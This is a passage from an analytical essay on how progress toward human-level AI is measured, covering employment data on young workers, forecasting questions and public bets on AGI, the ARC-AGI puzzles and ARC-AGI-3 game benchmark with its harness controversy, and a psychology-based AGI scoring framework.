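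Effects on profit are harder still to find. In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), 37% of organisations reported some effect on earnings, no more than the year before. That figure counts gains of any size equally, so the effect could have grown at firms that were already benefiting. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers. The figure is a reason to doubt that AI has already transformed most businesses, but it is very weak evidence of what AI can do.

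### Young workers

Employment data measure replacement more directly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no rise in unemployment among recent college graduates through summer 2026.

These findings may not conflict. Dominski and colleagues, who discuss both, compared American occupations between early 2023 and mid-2026. Occupations with larger increases in AI exposure did not lose employment overall, but they lost about 8% of their workers under 30 for every 12-point rise in exposure. Most of the decline was among young people without a degree, whom a study of graduates would miss. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which suggests that firms hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing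 ones. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

AI may have caused the decline by taking over the simpler tasks that beginners learn on. But interest rates also rose steeply in this period, the technology industry shrank after a pandemic boom, and remote work changed which jobs firms offered. When the researchers accounted for how common remote work was in each occupation, the decline among young workers shrank by up to half. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern, which makes a long-standing trend less likely. Even so, the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI was the cause, and studies in the Nordic countries found little effect on young workers.

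### Why ability and replacement differ

A firm might keep its employees even if a machine could do their jobs equally well. The machine might cost more, as Luna's running costs suggest it could in a small shop. The law may require a person to sign a tax return or take responsibility for a dismissal. Customers may want to deal with a human, and managers may reasonably refuse to give a new system access to the company's bank account until it has a long record of honest work. Firms have to reorganise to use AI well, although Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker is meant to avoid most of that. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks ability, unless adoption stays slow even where the machine is cheap, legal and easy to try.

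Firms can also replace people with a machine that is much less capable. Suppose a call centre's employees cost $5 for each query they answer. An AI attempts every query for 10 cents, resolves 70% of them and passes the rest to a person. The average cost becomes:

$$\$0.10 + 0.3 \times \$5 = \$1.60$$

The firm saves 68% and needs 70% fewer people to answer the same number of queries, even though the AI can't resolve three in ten of them. This works only if the AI can identify the queries it can't resolve, but it doesn't have to learn the rest of the job.

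The losses among young workers also don't closely follow AI's strengths. AI advanced most in technical occupations such as software development, but Dominski and colleagues found that those occupations contributed little to the decline. Most of it came from office support, especially customer service.

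## Checklists used to settle bets and forecasts

People who bet on human-level AI need a rule for deciding who has won, so they usually list the required achievements, set a deadline and choose somebody to settle disputes. They have to specify details that Turing and Wozniak could leave open.

### Four tasks for "weakly general AI"

The best-known list is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked them to predict when a single system would be able to do four things. An older copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, omits the word "weakly" and calls all four easy for a typical college-educated person:

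1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for conversation by text alone.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" has to be the trophy.
3. Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system works from pictures of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
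4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". It must be able to explain its exam answers and describe its progress in the game, so a developer can't simply join four specialised programs together. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

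In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

A strict judge could reject all three results. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in five-minute chats and needed a carefully written persona. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored about 89% on the original Winograd schemas and 78% on Winogrande, a harder set listed in the question as an example of a robust one. Other systems have since scored above 90%. GPT-4 learned from a large part of the public internet, so it had probably seen more than nine SAT exams.

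In 2020, DeepMind made Agent57, a program that could play the remaining game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos* reports that Agent57 beat a typical player's score in that game and 56 other Atari games, but could play only one of them well at a time. The program also couldn't hold a conversation or sit an exam.

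### Why the forecast moved later

At the end of August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of such a system was 19 April 2027. By June 2026, the forecast had moved 14 months later, to 23 June 2028, although Mollick had declared most of the list complete in between.

Both can be true because the forecast depends on the slowest task. The three results Mollick counted all dated from before August 2025, so forecasters already knew about them. His tally contained no new evidence about the Atari game or about one system doing everything.

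The date can also move later simply because time passes. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that forecasters originally gave to a system qualifying by date $t$. If none has qualified by date $s$, they have to discard the probability they had placed before it. The new median, $m$, then satisfies:

$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(s)}{2}$$

In August 2025, the forecasters gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 9 January 2026. When that date passed without one, the median should have moved to the point where $F$ was originally 62.5%. They had given 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in November 2028. This rough estimate is later than the actual June forecast, so the passage of time without a qualifying system could explain the whole delay, even if nobody became more pessimistic about AI.

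The requirement for a single system probably kept the date later too. A trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave that requirement and *Montezuma's Revenge* as the two reasons for betting against success in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*. The median forecast in a separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was at one point January 2026, even though the AI would have less than 30 minutes to learn. Only 61 people took part, so they may just have been more optimistic than the much larger group forecasting all four tasks.

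By late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had moved back to 3 September 2027. The forecast had changed a great deal before. The Decoder once reported a date of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community had predicted in early 2020.

### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question, about the first "general" AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its rules. The system must hold a two-hour conversation, which can include pictures and sound, with judges who deliberately ask questions that favour people. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. On two benchmarks, it must average 90% across a broad set of exam questions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

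The four tasks have to be possible for "at least some humans", whereas the weaker question uses tasks that most graduates should be able to do. However, the conversation and car-building tasks each require only one successful demonstration, so a robot that built the car once and then failed nine times would still satisfy the rule.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
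|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Some people think even the second list is too easy. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, gave a 76% chance that its author wouldn't want to call the winning system AGI. The author worried that a rigid system might pass without being able to develop new abilities for itself.

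### Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The terms appear in Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Marcus drew up five tasks with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and AI would have to do at least three:

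1. Watch films and explain accurately what is happening, who the characters are and what they want.
2. Read novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert. Joining existing libraries together doesn't count.
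5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised it to $500,000. Musk didn't reply.

Two years later, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. This bet would have been much easier for Marcus to win because, as he explained, he would have needed to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Musk again didn't respond. Most of the tasks in Marcus's next bet came from his examples of what AI would struggle to do.

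### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

At these odds, Brundage has to be very confident for the bet to be worth taking. If $p$ is his chance of winning, he breaks even when:

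$$2{,}000p = 20{,}000(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 10/11$, or about 91%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* were less confident than he was, giving him a 17% chance soon after the bet began.

Brundage and Marcus will choose a panel of judges together. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They are supposed to ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, defined as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems.

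The bet has no physical tasks, although Marcus's earlier lists included cooking, driving and babysitting. He and Brundage didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Hardware isn't always the main obstacle, though. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, people working with Claude took 181 minutes to complete a set of tasks that the model couldn't do alone. By May 2026, a newer Claude model did all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes.

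Removing the physical tasks made the list easier in one way, but the list also includes three tasks that very few people could do: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI could complete at most seven of the ten tasks without these, so Brundage needs it to complete at least one of them for him to win.

### How the ten tasks stand

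Marcus judged that in 2025 no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any (*Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). The review *2025 in AI predictions* gave a similar assessment, except that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In August 2026, a forecaster scoring her own predictions about AI still called AI agents' writing poor (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*).

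In this table, "disputed" means that reasonable judges could disagree about whether the evidence meets the wording.

| Task | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and summarise it without spoilers | Unmet | *2025 in AI predictions* accepted only the reading task, and only tentatively |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Disputed | *2025 in AI predictions* said "perhaps", while Marcus allowed that no task had been solved |
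| Write biographies and obituaries up to *New York Times* standard, without inventions | Unmet | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Disputed | AI does very well on some unfamiliar games and badly on others |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unmet | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unmet | The largest projects don't match the wording |
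| Write Pulitzer-level books | Unmet | Planned Obsolescence on the quality of AI writing |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Unmet | Planned Obsolescence on the quality of AI writing |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries | Disputed | AI has helped to prove famous theorems, with varying amounts of human direction |
| Convert arbitrary proofs for a computer to check | Disputed | Many machine-checked proofs exist, but mostly not of the kind the bet describes |

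None of the ten items is clearly met. The assessments of films, obituaries and legal briefs date from the end of 2025, so newer models may do better. The judges won't decide until after 2027.

### New games and old ones

AI systems completed several difficult games in 2026. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished a remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, in about 50 hours. GPT-6 Astra later completed the puzzle game *Portal* in 24 hours, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

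In September, Astra also won *NetHack*, a difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny believes this was the first recorded win by a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). But Astra could look things up, including in the game's source code. All of these games are also old enough that strategies for them are all over the internet, whereas the bet requires a new game.

The best evidence in Brundage's favour comes from games that researchers invented for testing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small puzzles, and the bet covers "almost any" video game.

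Results elsewhere are weaker. Planned Obsolescence describes agents playing the card game *Slay the Spire 2* using a harness built for the game. They won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one. In July, Mantell and Stewart reported that AI systems struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues, who wrote that a language model was almost certain to fail at a game it had not seen before. That claim is now too strong, given Astra's results, but nobody has shown that Astra can learn an ordinary new release as quickly as a person.

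### Porting Bun and writing from a description

The July 2026 port of Bun to the programming language Rust is a useful test case for the coding task. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, is far longer than 10,000 lines, so the port meets the size requirement.

The Bun port doesn't meet the rest of the bet's wording. The bet requires AI to work from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert. A port starts with a finished program, which specifies in great detail what the new version must do. Bun's developers are experts, and they had tests to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Passing those tests also can't prove that the code is free of bugs.

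Other large projects have similar problems. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. These would have taken a person weeks or months, but the agents' work wasn't perfect. Browsers and compilers also have unusually precise specifications, and developers can compare a new one with existing ones. A non-expert who wants software for a small business can't provide such a precise specification or a similar program for comparison.

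The "bug-free" standard may be unreasonable. Suppose a programmer makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 lines, at random. The chance of writing 10,000 lines without a mistake is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. A 50% chance would require fewer than one mistake per 14,000 lines. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a similar problem when Marcus first proposed the task in 2022, and one pointed out that software people use regularly still fails in surprising ways.

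### Machine-checked proofs

AI has made much more progress on computer-checked proofs. Besides the Riemann proof and OpenAI's manuscripts, Planned Obsolescence counts more than a dozen open questions for which agents had found proofs or counterexamples that passed a formal checker by August 2026.

These results still differ from the task in the bet, which is to translate an arbitrary published proof. A system that looks for its own proofs can choose problems and methods that suit the checker. It may also prove the right statement by a different route, as the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did.

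Marcus and Brundage later clarified the test after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system would have to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers should rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results the system can reach with limited extra reading. None of the proofs above amounts to such a trial, although the judges could decide without one that a system could pass.

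Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about reliability. A system that translates 86% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right about 5% of the time:

$$0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$$

Success in all 20 trials would be good evidence that a system's true success rate is above 86%, but not that it is close to 100%. A system with a 97% success rate would fail at least one trial, and therefore the test, nearly half the time.

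### Words that need a judge

Most of the uncertainty comes from a few expressions, and "reliably" is the hardest to avoid. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of 19 METR software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A judge could truthfully say that it could do most of these tasks or about a fifth of them.

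The gap may be much wider on very large projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some well-specified, easily checked software tasks that would take a person years. At 90% reliability, it predicts that the limit will be tasks that would take a person hours or days.

Forecasters can define reliability more precisely. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja describes a prediction about an AI chess referee that would have to catch players who touch one piece and then move another. The referee must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and, in unclear cases, should usually be able to give a reasonable justification for its decision. These rules leave some room for judgement but set an approximate pass mark.

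The bet allows "little or no human involvement" in the three prize-level tasks. Alpöge chose a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude made its technical advances, which seems like more than a little involvement. OpenAI says nearly all its mathematical results came from a single prompt, so those results may be better candidates. The judges would then have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a Nobel-quality scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

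Help with software is also difficult to classify. Astra built the harness it used to play *NetHack*, and Kenny didn't even read it. An earlier Manifold market, *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025*, allowed developers to make general improvements during a game but not to give hints about a particular obstacle. That rule is sensible, but developers could still learn about an obstacle and then make a nominally general improvement that solves it.

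Judging prize-level writing is largely a matter of taste. A panel can check an obituary for invented facts, and Marcus and Brundage set the *New York Times* as a standard, but there is no equivalent check for a great novel. The judges can't just wait for the prize committee, because a book can satisfy the bet without winning a Pulitzer. Some judges would probably also read a book differently if they knew an AI had written it.

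Even the person who wrote a prediction can be unsure what it meant. *Hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's prediction that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference that year. When AI found important proofs, she first decided she had been wrong. Readers then objected that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers themselves. She concluded that the prediction was ambiguous but that AI had beaten it "in spirit".

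She also asked two AI models for help with scoring, and they gave different answers on whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party. One answered that this had probably happened but gone unpublished, and the other that it probably hadn't happened. She noted that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. Checklists may therefore exaggerate progress on the less clearly defined work that people do.

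### Bets with narrower terms

A bet with more precise terms can still cause an argument. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that image generators would soon combine details correctly. They agreed on five scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a program could draw at least three of them perfectly, with ten attempts at each.

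Alexander claimed victory after three months, using Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and readers disputed the result. The bet stayed open until 2025, when a newer model drew the original scenes and he announced that he had won. The terms were much clearer than those of the Marcus–Brundage bet and explicitly allowed one success in ten attempts, but nobody had planned for replacing the people with robots.

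A numerical pass mark doesn't prevent disputes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether the AI had to exist before the competition or could attempt the questions afterwards. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though none solved the hardest problem.

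Other bettors have relied on benchmarks and computing costs. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several events would happen by January 2026. One of these events was an AI scoring above 80% on every subject in a large set of exam questions. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. Such events are easier to judge than the quality of a screenplay, but a high exam score is weaker evidence of general ability than a great screenplay.

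### A checklist without judges

Anyone can publish a checklist and mark it themselves. For example, one author keeps a long "roadmap" to AGI on the website maraoz and invites readers to email him when somebody completes an item. He marked another eleven items complete in November 2026.

Some ticks are easy to defend, such as AI beating people at chess, but others depend heavily on the author's opinion. He credits Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, with being able to "discuss philosophy meaningfully with a human". He also ticked the sale of an AI-generated artwork for more than $100,000 because of a picture from the series *Chromie Squiggle*, which was drawn by a simple program that most people wouldn't call AI.

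The list also counts achievements by different systems. Its first section has nine contests, from noughts and crosses to drone racing, each completed by a different program. This is a reasonable way to record the progress of AI as a field, but it can't show that any one system is general. The author still hasn't ticked the coffee test, the robot college student or Nilsson's employment test.

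## Tests built to measure learning and ability directly

The tests described so far take their tasks from human life or from existing games and exams. Some researchers instead define intelligence first and then build a test to fit the definition. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues compare AI systems with people on a list of mental abilities.

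### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

A program that learned Hearts in ten games would therefore be far more intelligent than one that needed ten million to play equally well, if both started with the same knowledge of cards. That condition is hard to meet, because a program that had already learned a thousand similar card games might also need only ten games of Hearts. LeCun's critics make the same objection about the teenager's driving lessons.

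Chollet tried to avoid the problem with puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. Each puzzle in the original set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first grid of each pair might be black with several green outlines. In the second grid, the space inside every closed outline has turned yellow, while any outline with a gap is unchanged. The test-taker gets a new grid of outlines and has to colour the right cells. Solving the puzzle requires understanding that a closed shape has an inside, but it doesn't require language or facts about the world. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that people solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds.

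### How the puzzles wore out

The puzzles were much harder for machines. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately did badly, even as they grew larger. Scores did not rise sharply until 2024, when some contestants began training their models further on each puzzle's examples during the test, and OpenAI released models that reasoned at length before answering.

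By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It also scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 whose puzzles take people about five minutes each.

Part of this skill may come from training on large amounts of data, which Chollet had wanted to prevent. The foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, keeps the scored puzzles private so that models can't memorise the answers. But a developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, then check the solutions and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, an unseen puzzle is no longer very different from those the model has trained on.

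The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the puzzles, though this doesn't show how much that knowledge contributed to its score.

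### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things.

The games wait for the player's next move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To avoid testing cultural knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go".

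They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. They also made sure that a program playing at random for a million steps couldn't get through the later levels.

Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the rest. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps secret but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. It reserves the other 55 for its prize competition.

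The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level at their first attempt. The designers used this threshold to decide which games to keep, though six or more people solved many of them.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If a successful human player of roughly median efficiency completes a level in $h$ actions, and the system takes $a$, its score for the level is:

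$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The score is the square of the ratio of the person's actions to the system's, so a system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. That strategy had worked in a 2025 preview contest, where the winner used a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen, then explored as many as it could.

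Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure on one level, but the bonus can't make up for levels the system never completes.

Very different players can get the same total score, and a system that never finishes a game can outscore one that finishes every game. A system that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels in each game and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%.

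A score of 100% is also well above the ordinary person's score, because the baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

These are the best-known results on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
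|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

The first figure has been revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and that Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten human players. In April the foundation switched to the median, which is less demanding and probably explains most of the increase for Opus 4.6. Every model scored below 1% under both baselines.

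Opus 5's score in July was nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize credited the improvement to better reasoning, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

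Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, much of what went into the score was earlier practice on similar games, which the action count leaves out. The count includes only the moves a system makes in a new game, so it measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency.

### Why the harness matters

At first, ARC Prize wanted no special harness. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of a fourth game, but in a fifth game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence in such a result comes from the people who wrote the harness, and it may not carry over to other games.

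OpenAI complained that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It could see its earlier moves and short notes, but had very little record of why it had made those moves. Once the history became too long, the oldest moves disappeared too.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the models played different sets of games, and OpenAI's set was easier.

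Chollet accepted part of the complaint. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and testers reported them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. One uses its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the Provider Adapter, which adds the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and managing long conversations.

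For Astra, this made far more difference than how hard the model was set to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. At that setting, the adapter presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from how it handles a long history.

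TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra was still a very large improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar settings on the easier games.

The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the 99.9% score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. However, outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly what the model remembers.

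### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part of this definition within the games. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to win.

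However, the games test only a few of the skills a person can learn. Each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and predictable results for every action, unlike most of life. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

Some of its earlier publicity was less cautious. Semafor reported that the foundation said the test would warn when true AGI arrived. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation released its data on human players and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Since Astra's result, anyone who denies that AGI has arrived needs evidence other than this data, though the result doesn't prove that it has. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the ARC tests as diagnostic references, not definitions of reasoning, which is a safer way to use them.

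Efficiency in actions also differs from efficiency in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so the model was about 27 times as expensive. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't count thinking between moves.

One model has scored 99.9% on the adapter version of the test, so newer models can show improvement only on the standard harness. ARC Prize is considering how its next test might measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

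### Ten abilities from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to cover a much wider range of mental abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include people who often disagree about AI, such as Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

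To decide which abilities matter, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it from a century of data on which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The researchers adapted these into ten areas worth 10% each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
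| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. The framework lets assessors choose the best tests available at the time, rather than use a fixed set of questions, and judge the results by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors could give the same model different scores.

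Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and keep what was learned. The tasks testing this ability include recalling a story after a delay and consistently applying a person's corrections without a reminder. The researchers treat retrieval as a separate ability. GPT-5 could recall a great deal from its training, though it sometimes made things up. It didn't add its own experiences to that knowledge. These scores fit Patel's view that a lack of continual learning holds AI back at work.

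The published scores stop at GPT-5 and don't cover the models of late 2026. A new score could rise less than Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 might suggest, because the main abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests (inferring rules, planning and adapting to feedback) all belong to on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, so a perfect result would add only three.

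### What an average can hide

Imagine two systems that apply for a job in an accounts office. The first gets 90% of the available marks in every area. The second gets full marks in nine areas and zero for long-term memory storage. Their totals are:

$$\frac{10 \times 90}{10} = 90\% \qquad \frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90\%$$

The second applicant might be brilliant on its first morning, but it would need the same briefing the next day and would repeat any mistake that somebody had corrected. An employer would see a large difference between the two that the total doesn't show.

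Changing the weights does little to fix this. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine areas split the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall only from 57% to about 51%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks and takes the tenth root, would penalise the gap much more heavily. The first applicant would still score 90%, but the second would score zero.

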